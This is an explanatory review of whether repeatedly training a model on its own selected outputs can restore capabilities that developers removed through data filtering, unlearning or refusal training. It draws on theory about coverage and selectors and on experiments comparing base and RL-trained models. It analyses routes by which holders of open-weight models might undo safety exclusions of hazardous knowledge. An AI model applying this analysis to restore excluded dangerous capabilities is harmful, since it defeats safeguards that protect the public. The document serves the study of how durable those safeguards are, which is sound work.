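# Can curated self-generated data restore capabilities that training deliberately excluded?

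## What it means to exclude a capability, and how a model is retrained on its own outputs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It computes these probabilities using millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The model's abilities, such as translating French or explaining how a virus enters a cell, come from this training. Developers who want a model to lack an ability can therefore leave the relevant text out of the training data. They can also try to train the ability away afterwards, or train the model to refuse requests for it.

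Developers exclude some capabilities because some knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security can help people do serious harm. The problem is hardest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users of such a model can disable any external safeguard, change the weights and share copies that the developer has no reliable way to recall. Someone with the weights might then try to restore an excluded capability. The obvious way is to train the model on the missing text. A less obvious way, which doesn't require that text, is to have the model produce many outputs, train it on the best ones, and repeat. Whether that could work depends on what the exclusion left in the model and what the repeated training adds.

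### Where capabilities come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages. Developers collect and clean the data, then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training comes next and is much cheaper. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or runs a piece of code. The base model is the model before whichever later training is under discussion.

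A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Rathi and Radford (2026) make a stronger claim in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training draws them out in a form people can use. Developers now often intervene at both stages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining text for sexual content and personal data, followed by separate safety training, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later.

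### Four ways to exclude a capability

Data filtering can remove whole documents or smaller pieces of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed whole documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Their pipeline checked every document against a list of suspect terms. If a document contained two or more, a small classifier, a model trained to sort texts, decided whether to keep it. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. This also removed a good deal of harmless biology, which the team accepted in order to miss fewer hazardous documents.

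Rathi and Radford filter single tokens because an otherwise harmless page can contain a sentence about the excluded subject. They give the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from occasional French phrases quoted in its English training documents. A token filter can exclude such phrases and keep the rest of the page, either by loss masking or by removal. Loss masking leaves the token in the model's input but does not train the model to predict it. Removal skips that training too, and replaces the token with a blank marker. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the masked subject.

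Refusal training leaves the data alone. Developers show a finished model dangerous requests and train it to decline them.

Unlearning, the loosest of the terms, commonly means any training applied after the original training to remove knowledge or a skill. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want a stricter definition. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning is exact if the procedure produces models with the same distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if the two distributions are within a stated distance of each other. They argue that much of what is called unlearning instead lowers the probability of certain outputs, scrambles the model's internal activity on certain subjects, overwrites one answer with another, or teaches the model to say it does not know. By their definition,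 unlearning has to match the result of training on filtered data, at least if the filter caught all of F.

These methods can leave a capability in three different states.

An excluded capability may be *never learned*, because the model saw nothing that would teach it. It may be *partly learned*, either from excluded text that the filter missed, as with GPT-2's French, or from the permitted text, which may teach much of the same thing. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, kept a chess model from training on replies to check, and it still ranked the legal replies almost as well as a model that had trained on them. Or the capability may be *suppressed*, meaning that the model learned it and later training hid or damaged it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites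 work that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place.

The method used to exclude a capability does not reliably determine which state the model ends up in. Refusal training almost by definition leaves the capability suppressed. Filtering aims for "never learned" but may reach only "partly learned". Unlearning has often produced suppression, whatever its aim. A poor test score does not identify the state either, because all three states can produce one. A better guide is how much data or computation it takes to bring the skill up to the level of a model that never had it excluded. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses this measure on models of protein sequences rather than ordinary language.

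### Capability and tendency, fact and skill

Finding that a model doesn't do something is different from finding that it can't. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference mathematically. More of a capability only ever raises the chance of success at a task, whereas too much or too little of a tendency, which the paper calls a propensity, can cause failure. For example, a model might be offered a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a reckless model and a timid one will both miss it, even if they can calculate the averages.

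A model's ordinary behaviour is poor evidence that an ability has been excluded. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) looked for one unusual kind of answer, a "non-causal solution frame", in 300 ordinary responses from three commercial models and found none. The same models produced it in 75 of 90 trials when asked for it outright. So "capability" should mean what a model can do when someone prompts it well or trains it lightly. If a loop of retraining turns a model that refuses into one that complies, it has changed the model's tendency to use a capability it already had. That may matter a great deal for safety, but it does not count as restoring a capability.

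Filtering also seems to affect the two differently. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but does little against tendencies that don't need such knowledge, such as rudeness or readiness to help with a harmful request. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile their own results with less encouraging ones on toxic text.

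Excluding a skill is different from excluding a fact. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents often contained the answer (for 55% of questions with the smaller of two models and 30% with the larger). For reasoning questions, they almost never did. Those answers drew a little on each of many documents that showed how to carry out a similar procedure. A skill is therefore harder to filter out than a fact, because the documents that teach it are spread across the corpus, while a fact may appear in only a handful of documents.

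A model can sometimes recover excluded facts too. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". The model could then identify the city as Paris and name a food people eat there, though no single training document was enough to identify it. The effect was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complex patterns. It was possible because the distances together determined which city it was. Practice will not produce an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's telephone number, when the retained text contains no evidence about it.

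### One round of the loop

A model is retrained on its own outputs through a generate-select-retrain loop. Consider a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly one time in ten. Sampling is random, so the model can give different answers to the same sum. If it generates twenty answers to each of a thousand sums, about 2,000 of the 20,000 answers will be right. A calculator identifies those, and fine-tuning on them makes right answers more probable. The next round starts from the improved model, which produces more right answers to train on, including answers to some sums it had not solved before.

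The calculator here is the selector, meaning it decides which outputs to keep. A selector can also be less dependable, such as a person, a reward model (a second model trained to predict what people would prefer), or the model itself scoring its own work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes selection by a reward model under the name rejection sampling and calls it widely used and poorly documented.

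An early form of the idea comes from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration. A neural network, the apprentice, plays Hex against itself. A slow search program, the expert, looks ahead from the positions that arise and finds better moves than the network would have picked. The network trains to imitate those moves, the improved network guides the search, and the cycle repeats. The system started with no knowledge of good play and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Its success depended heavily on the search, which uses the exact rules of Hex and can find strong moves that the network rates as unlikely.

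*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to language models. Among other tests, the researchers had GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options. Given ten worked examples in the prompt, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on it, and used the new model to generate the next batch. They repeated this until the model stopped improving. The final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

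Two features of STaR matter for excluded skills. First, the filter checks only the final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that reaches the right option, and with five options a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Second, the loop stalls on questions the model never answers correctly, because they add nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answers to such questions as hints, asked for reasoning that led to them, and trained on that reasoning with the hints deleted, a step they called rationalization. On addition, GPT-J began below 1% on two-digit sums, and sixteen rounds of STaR brought it to 89.5% across sums of one to five digits, with the hints making progress especially quick. But worked examples in the prompt had shown the model the method, and the hints contained the answers. Even with this help, the model had to start somewhat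 above chance for the loop to work.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a close relative. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a question x with true answer y, let the model sample reasoning r̂ and an answer ŷ. Zelikman and colleagues write the direction in which training should move the weights as

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ],

with the sum running over the questions. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is zero for every wrong answer, so wrong samples vanish from the sum. What remains is an instruction to make the correct samples more probable, and fine-tuning on a filtered set does much the same.

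Current methods differ from this in some details. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is one round of the loop, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, using the same questions and answer checker. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the group's average, so it learns from failures too. It also draws new samples from the current model at every step, 300 times in that study, while the iterated version of the fine-tuning did so three times. But GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, so it can stall in the same way as STaR. GRPO's additions helped in Chaudhry's comparison, whereas *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training on correct samples alone performed about as well as more elaborate methods. The two families are similar enough that results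 from one bear on the other.

### Counting attempts

The loop depends on rare successes, so a single-try score isn't enough to judge whether it can work. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, pass@1 is 5%, pass@20 is about 64% and pass@64 is about 96%. When p is one in a million, pass@64 is still under one in ten thousand, and when p is zero, pass@k is zero for every k.

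A high pass@k shows hidden ability only on tasks where guessing is unlikely to succeed. For example, a model that guesses blindly on a four-way multiple-choice question has a pass@8 of about 90%.

Pass@k is used to estimate coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives to the outputs the loop is meant to find. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make coverage central to their account of how a model can improve when it is the only judge of its outputs.

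### Where a restored capability could come from

Suppose that someone runs the loop on a model with an excluded skill, and the skill appears. It could have come from four places.

One source of a restored capability is the probability that the model already assigned to the right outputs. Huang and colleagues start from the principle that self-training without outside feedback cannot create information the model lacks. It can bring out what they call hidden knowledge, which is present in the model but seldom appears in its outputs. A suppressed skill is a clear example of such knowledge.

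Another is generalisation from the retained data. A model that has never shown the skill may still have most of the abilities it requires, and practice on related tasks may combine them. The chess model above had clearly learned much of the skill this way before anyone trained it on check. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved as benign.

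The selector can also supply information. Suppose a model must open a four-digit combination lock it has never read about. It tries codes at random until one opens the lock, then trains on that code. Afterwards it gives the right code every time. The model generated every code it tried, but the lock supplied the knowledge of which one was right. An answer key adds information in the same way, and STaR's hints do so explicitly. Huang and colleagues' principle doesn't rule this out because it covers only improvement without outside feedback.

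Last, the knowledge may come from outside text or another model. Outside text includes worked examples in a prompt and documents fetched by a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use such documents. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation, and the knowledge may then come directly from an unfiltered teacher.

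The question is which of these sources remain after developers filter the training data. Filtering aims to lower the probability the model gives to the right outputs. It leaves much of the retained data in place and doesn't affect selectors or outside text. However, someone who can supply a reliable selector or the right documents for a dangerous subject already has part of what the filter was meant to deny. No published experiment appears to have run the whole loop on a model whose training data was filtered for safety, so the answer has to come from theory and from experiments that each test one part of the loop.

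## Theory: what repeated selection can and cannot add

The simplest mathematical version of the loop treats a model as a list of every possible output and its probability. Selection changes the probabilities, and retraining makes the model match the new list exactly. Real training is less exact, but we can use this version to determine how fast a rare output can spread and which outputs can never appear.

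### The loop as reweighting

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a complete output x, and let w(x) be a weight that expresses the selector's preference. An output with weight 2 gets through selection twice as often, per sample, as an output with weight 1. After one round,

p₁(x) = p₀(x) · w(x) / Z₀,

where Z₀ is the average weight of the base model's outputs. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The second round does the same to p₁, so the weight enters twice, and after t rounds

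p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · w(x)^t,

where ∝ means "proportional to". The constant drops out if we compare two outputs, a and b:

p_t(a) / p_t(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] · [w(a) / w(b)]^t.

If the selector favours a over b by ten to one, the ratio of a to b grows tenfold every round, so an output that starts a million times rarer than its rival becomes equally common after six rounds. But if p₀(a) is zero, p_t(a) is zero for every t, however strongly the selector favours a. If the selector does not distinguish a from b, their ratio never changes.

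Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this picture into theorems. Their starting point was image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the picks have found their way into datasets on which people train new models. In the mathematical version, a user sees K outputs and picks x_k with probability

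e^{r(x_k)} / [e^{r(x₁)} + … + e^{r(x_K)}],

where the reward r measures how much the user likes an output. As K grows, the distribution of the picks approaches the reweighting formula with w(x) = e^{r(x)}. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) uses the same limit for curators with differing tastes, because the formulas for a finite K are much harder to solve.

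When K is finite, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends on the outputs it competes against but is always less than K. Ten rounds of picking one picture in four therefore multiply any output's probability by less than 4¹⁰, or about a million.

The main theorem concerns a loop that trains only on the picks. It assumes that the reward has a maximum r* over the base model's outputs, that the base model gives positive probability to outputs with that reward, and that retraining can reproduce any distribution exactly. The loop then converges to the base model's distribution, restricted to the outputs with reward r* and rescaled. Since r* is only the best reward the base model could already reach, it may be well below the best imaginable. Ferbach and colleagues also show that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance.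 Progress slows as the outputs' rewards become more similar, and stops when they are all equal.

One experiment illustrated this with a model that generated small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and 2,500 were selected using a reward based on a separate classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane. Over ten rounds the output collapsed to aeroplanes. The model had already learned aeroplanes from its original training data, so there were plenty of aeroplane images to select from in the first round.

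Repeated curation is closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises reward minus β times the model's distance from its starting point. The exact solution to that objective is proportional to p₀(x)·e^{r(x)/β}. In the large-K limit, t rounds of curation give the same distribution as this solution with β = 1/t, so each extra round is equivalent to weakening the penalty for moving away from the base model.

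Mixing reference data, from the original corpus or the original model, into each round's training set can limit how far repeated selection moves the model. Let λ be the ratio of curated outputs to reference data in that set. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than it started, and that if λ is below 1/(K−1), the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution however many rounds are run. Selection multiplies a single output's probability by at most K, but curated outputs make up only λ/(1+λ) of the training set, so dilution removes most of this gain. The output can therefore never become more than 1/(1 − λ(K−1)) times as probable as it was in the reference data.

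With four candidates per choice and one curated output for every four reference documents, that limit is a factor of four. A skill that appears in one output in 10,000 would never get past four in 10,000, even after a thousand rounds. Someone trying to restore an excluded skill would therefore have to let the curated outputs dominate, and give up some of the stability that real data provide. (Reference data containing the skill would return it directly, but that is retraining on the missing text.)

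### How rare is too rare

Probabilities of exactly zero hardly matter in practice, because a language model's final layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so every sequence of tokens has some chance of appearing. Under the formula, repeated selection could therefore make any sequence more likely, but a selector can only choose among outputs that have actually been sampled.

As with pass@k, the chance that n samples include an output of probability s is 1 − (1 − s)^n. It takes 1/s samples on average to get the first one. When n is well below 1/s, the chance is close to n·s, so it shrinks in proportion to s.

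Consider a selector that always recognises a correct output. In each round the model produces groups of 16 outputs, the selector keeps a correct one from any group that contains one, and retraining matches the kept outputs exactly. If correct outputs have share p before the round, they have share 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ after it. Starting from one in 10,000:

| Round | Share of correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% |
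| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

The share of correct outputs grows almost sixteenfold per round while they are rare, then levels off. *BOND* (2024) points out that taking the best of N from a model that already produces the best of N is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. So four rounds with groups of 16 match a single round with groups of 65,536. Repetition greatly reduces the sampling needed, because each training example takes 16 samples per round instead of 65,536 at once.

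With unlimited samples, selection could raise the share of correct outputs from one in 10¹² to about 67% in ten rounds and nearly 100% in eleven. But if each round consists of a million groups, or 16 million samples, the expected number of correct outputs in the first round is 0.000016, so the selector would almost certainly have none to choose. Exact retraining on the kept outputs would then reduce the share of correct outputs to zero. Starting from one in 10,000, the same number of samples would contain about 1,600 correct outputs.

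The practical boundary therefore depends on the sampling budget as well as the model. *MInTRL* (2026) argues that the same is true of reinforcement learning, because with a limited number of samples, training proceeds as though outputs too rare to show up earned no reward. It also distinguishes between outputs that sampling can reach and a larger set that training could still learn from if someone supplied them. Correcting a few tokens can bring an output that sampling would not reach into this larger set. For outputs outside the larger set, the paper does not guarantee that the model can learn reliably, even from a corrected answer.

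This is also why *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats pass@k only as a working measure of what a model can reach. If a thousand samples contain no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level, or it could be one in a trillion. The test score is zero in both cases, but the loop would do very well in the first and achieve nothing in the second.

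*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a small empirical check, which trained models to produce a particular quotation and rewarded them only when it appeared. Success depended strongly on how probable the quotation was before training, and models with no measurable probability of producing it failed to learn it.

### Coverage, and ways around it

The sharpening analysis by Huang and colleagues puts a number on how much probability the loop needs to start with. It concerns a model that acts as its own selector, preferring the outputs to which it gives the highest probability. Write y*(x) for the single most probable answer to a prompt x. The coverage coefficient is

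C_cov = E[1 / p₀(y*(x) | x)],

the average, over prompts, of the number of samples needed to see that answer once. A small coefficient means good coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the base model's samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C_cov/ε², up to a logarithmic factor and a term for the size of the model class. Here ε is the share of prompts on which the method may fail. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning comes close to this limit with about C_cov/ε samples per prompt. Better engineering therefore cannot do much about poor coverage in a plain generate-select-retrain loop without outside feedback.

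Self-selection makes a model more likely to give the answer it already rates highest, and when the model lacks the skill, that answer will usually be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' tests, heavier selection sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness.

With an outside selector, the same kind of coefficient applies to correct answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance that N samples include no optimal answer is at most C/N, where C is the average of one over the probability of an optimal answer. A single very hard question can make this average misleading. If a model has a one-half chance of answering each of 99 questions correctly and a 10⁻¹² chance on the hundredth, C is about ten billion, although the loop would work well on the other 99. *Post-Training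 with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) avoids this problem by treating each question separately. If the model's probability of answering a question correctly is α, the number of checks that training needs grows roughly as 1/α. On questions where the base model does little better than random typing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. This is called the base model barrier.

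In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how ordinary pretraining produces coverage. They find that coverage can improve faster than the average prediction error and is a better predictor of the success of best-of-N sampling. But they assume that the training data already contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability, and remark that there is little hope of good coverage otherwise. In one of their toy examples, a coin rarely lands heads. If the training set happens to contain only tails, the best-fitting model gives heads a probability of zero. A filter that deliberately removes every head has the same effect. However, the example has no other coins from which the model could learn about heads, while a language model's training data usually contain a great deal of related material.

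Online exploration can relax the coverage condition. The learner adds a bonus for trying informative answers, rather than drawing answers at random from the current model. Huang and colleagues show that this replaces C_cov in the bound on samples with a measure of how much one answer reveals about others. For example, if d known features determine how good every answer is, the learner can work out each feature's importance from a modest number of well-chosen trials, then identify a good answer it has never drawn. In the simplest such models, the number of samples grows polynomially with d, while plain filtering can need exponentially many.

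This is an exception to the idea that a loop can only amplify what it happens to sample. It depends on the model class having the right shared structure, and it reduces the number of samples that need reward checks more than it reduces computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyze the two separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Exploration can keep the number of reward checks small even when coverage is poor. But in their framework, the number of samples every algorithm must draw from the model still grows with the coverage coefficient, unless a strong penalty for departing from the base model makes the task easier. They also found that, under further assumptions, exploring an answer piece by piece requires coverage only of single tokens, which is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole answers.

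Good coverage at the start does not guarantee success either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model finds the best answer within about six tries on average, yet a standard form of reinforcement learning drives that answer's probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. This "coverage collapse", as they call it, can happen because gradient training raises an answer's score in proportion to how common the answer already is. Suppose the model produces the best answer 10% of the time, a decent one 80% of the time and a worthless one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The decent answer's score rises about three and a half times as fast as the best answer's, so the best answer becomes less likely despite its higher reward.

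The idealised loop cannot fail this way, because exact reweighting always raises the best answer's probability relative to the second best. The remedy in the 2026 paper brings real training closer to the idealised loop by penalising distance from the most recent model at each stage, instead of from the original one. The exact solution for each stage is the most recent model's distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward, which is the same reweighting formula.

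### How much a selector contributes

Picking one output from K conveys at most log₂K bits, because there are only K possible choices. One pick from 16 therefore conveys at most four bits. Raising an output's probability from one in 10,000 to near certainty takes about 13.3 bits, so it requires at least four rounds of such picks. Starting from one in 10¹² takes about 40 bits, which is why the idealised calculation gives about ten rounds.

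The average effect of selection is smaller than this maximum. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, corrected a formula that many earlier papers had used for the distance between a model and its best-of-n version. The standard measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

ln(n) − (n−1)/n.

Earlier work treated this limit as an equality. For n = 16 the limit is 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits, but selection can move the model much less than that. If a model tosses a fair coin and the selector keeps heads whenever it appears, selection can never move the model by more than one bit, while the limit keeps growing with n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar limits for several other measures of distance.

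These limits are high over a whole training run, since a million picks from groups of 16 could carry up to four million bits. But if all 16 outputs in a group are wrong in the same way, picking one gives no information about the skill. Whether a selector can pass on a capability efficiently therefore depends on what kind of capability it is.

Repeated selection works poorly for arbitrary facts. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits. A model guessing blindly needs ten billion tries on average to hit it, and learning that one guess is wrong rules out almost nothing. Finding the first number doesn't help with the second, so a thousand numbers take a thousand times as many guesses. The selector also has to know the numbers or have some way to test them, and at that point it would be simpler to train the model on a list of them.

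Selection works differently when the missing skill is a rule that someone can check. Suppose a model can write 65,536 short programs, and exactly one of them sorts any list into order. Sixteen bits are enough to identify it, and the selector doesn't need to know how to sort efficiently, only to run each program on some jumbled lists and check the results. The chosen program also sorts lists that no one tested, so a few bits of selection yield an unlimited number of correct answers. Repeated selection is therefore most likely to restore excluded skills in which success is easy to recognise but hard to produce, provided that the model sometimes succeeds.

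Selectors that check each step can relax even that condition. A four-digit lock may need 10,000 tries if it responds only to the full code, but at most 40 if it clicks at every correct digit. More generally, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that for an answer of N tokens with k options for each, checking only the finished answer can take on the order of k^N queries in the worst case, whereas checking after every token takes about N·k. With step-by-step checking, training can go beyond what the base model could reach.

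It does so by relying heavily on the checker. Anyone who can tell whether any partial answer is still on the right path can work out the whole answer by elimination, so the skill is in effect already present in the checker. Existing software may easily provide partial checks for a formal proof or a computer program. In a subject where only the finished result can be tested, partial checks may be impossible without the expertise that the developers excluded.

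### Careless selection and no selection

An imperfect selector is often good enough, depending on the kind of errors it makes. For example, if a selector accepts every correct output and a random 1% of wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 100. If one in 10,000 outputs is correct at the start, the share of correct outputs rises to about 1% after one round, 50% after two, and 99% after three.

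Consistent errors are worse, because the selector gives a wrong output that always passes the same weight as a correct one. By the comparison formula, the ratio between them then doesn't change. If the mistake starts at one in 1,000 outputs and the correct output at one in 10,000, the loop removes everything else and settles at ten mistakes for every correct output. The rarer the skill is in the base model, the more likely it is that some mistake the selector accepts is more common than the skill, and the loop will then mostly amplify that mistake. STaR's answer checker had this kind of flaw, as it accepted bad reasoning whenever it led to the right option.

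Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analysed deliberate interference. They imagined a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that a share φ of the choices follows a hostile reward r̃ and the rest follow the honest reward r. With many candidates per choice, the weight in each round becomes a mixture,

w(x) = (1 − φ) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^r] + φ · e^{r̃(x)} / E[e^{r̃}].

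Whether the honest reward rises depends on the covariance between the two rewards across the model's outputs. If outputs that score well on one tend to score well on the other, the honest reward still rises. If the covariance is negative, that guarantee fails, and the honest reward may oscillate or fall. Adding real data is not enough on its own to prevent this. The same calculation applies to a judge who is honest but confused. A judge who likes fluent, confident answers will help the model improve if such answers also tend to be correct, and may hinder it otherwise.

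With no selection at all, the loop tends to destroy rare abilities. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the simplest case, a bell curve that is refitted each round to samples drawn from the previous fit. The estimated variance is right on average in any one round, but the random errors compound over rounds and the typical width shrinks towards zero, which is known as model collapse. Drawing more samples per round slows the collapse but does not stop it. In one dimension, the expected width after a hundred rounds is about 6% of the original with ten samples a round, and about 78% with a hundred.

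In a language model, rare outputs are the equivalent of the curve's tails. Outputs that don't appear in a round's samples get no support from that round's training, so an excluded skill is likely to be among the first things lost. Selection protects the outputs it favours but speeds up the loss of everything else. That loss can also harm the skill, since later rounds need variation to select from.

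Real data can prevent the collapse. Bertrand and colleagues show that retraining remains stable if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and each round keeps a large enough share of real examples. In their experiments with images of human faces, a model trained repeatedly on its own output degraded visibly, while one trained on half real and half generated images stayed about as good as one trained on real images alone. But stability here means staying close to the original data, so if developers filtered those data, a stable model would still largely lack what they removed.

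### Where the theory stops

Training a neural network on one output also changes the probabilities of outputs it has never sampled, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. Almost everything above leaves out this effect and considers only outputs that the model has already sampled. A model trained on its own correct sums, for example, gets better at sums it has never attempted. Training on related outputs could raise an answer's probability from one in 10¹² to one in 10,000, from which four rounds of selection would be enough, but it could just as well lower that probability further.

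The theorems handle generalisation in one of two ways. Ferbach and colleagues assume that retraining can produce any distribution, which removes generalisation from the problem. Most of the detailed results on coverage and exploration use models whose internal features are fixed in advance, so training adjusts only how those features combine. This allows some generalisation, but only through features learned in pretraining. In a real network the features themselves can change during the loop, and Huang and colleagues list the representations that models learn under self-training as an open problem. The theory therefore describes what happens to a skill once it starts to appear among the samples, but it cannot yet predict whether practice on permitted tasks, or new combinations of existing skills, will make an excluded skill appear there in the first place.

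## Experiments on self-training in ordinary models

Only experiments can show whether practice brings a missing skill into a model's samples. The usual test gives the base model and the trained model the same questions, with many tries at each. If training only made existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up as the number of tries grows, but if it added new ones, the trained model should stay ahead. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, a method closely related to the self-training loop.

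### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute by running this test on Qwen and LLaMA models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using questions on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained counterpart. In another run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

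A base model with hundreds of tries might reach the right number through bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had 25 questions that it answered correctly at least once, but in less than 5% of its tries. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

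On a set of contest problems, the base model solved almost every question that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities. Some of their evidence is thin, because they used only two questions to measure how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's reasoning. The pass@k results are much stronger evidence. Six training algorithms gave similar outcomes, and sampling 32 answers per question during training, instead of 8, helped only slightly.

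A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, did solve more questions than its base model, no matter how many tries both were given. So a model of that size could learn to solve more of the questions, but reinforcement learning on its own samples had not taught it to.

### Questions gained and lost

A model that starts solving ten questions and stops solving ten others keeps the same average score. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared base and trained models question by question. They counted the questions solved at least once by both models, by only the trained model, by only the base model, and by neither. Each model had 4,096 or 8,192 tries per maths question, and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions.

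In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models could still solve 93% to 99% of the questions their base models could solve. Newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the questions they solved, and all six models lost more questions than they gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning, gained 48 questions out of 3,404 and lost 175.

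Some of this turnover is chance. A model that solves a question about once in 8,000 tries may succeed in one batch of 8,192 and fail in the next, so the results of two runs of the same model would differ on some questions. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, not a split as uneven as 48 to 175.

Results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that software generates and checks, vary widely by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on the first try and its base model 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries. On a leg-counting task, ProRL succeeded 28% of the time on the first try and the base model 4%, but within 1,024 tries the base model's success rate was 40% and ProRL's was 30%.

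Coverage did expand on three tasks: arc_1d (transforming a row of digits), boxnet (which requires answers in a structured data format), and a version of graph colouring with 20 vertices. ProRL kept its lead on these up to the largest number of tries. Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The base model may have managed each step but rarely all of them in one answer, in which case rewarding complete answers taught it to combine them. Or ProRL may have learned to write answers in the form the checker accepts. The researchers tidied the answers' formatting before scoring them, but ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data, so formatting could still explain part of its lead.

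The choice of starting models also limited what the study could find. ProRL's base model was a distilled reasoner that already solved about 91% of the maths questions before reinforcement learning. OLMo-2-0425-1B, a weaker model, started at about 56% and had more room to improve. After training, it solved 83 maths questions it hadn't solved before, but failed on 104 it had previously solved. The newly solved questions made up 10% of its successes. However, that comparison allowed only 256 tries, so more questions could have moved between solved and unsolved by chance.

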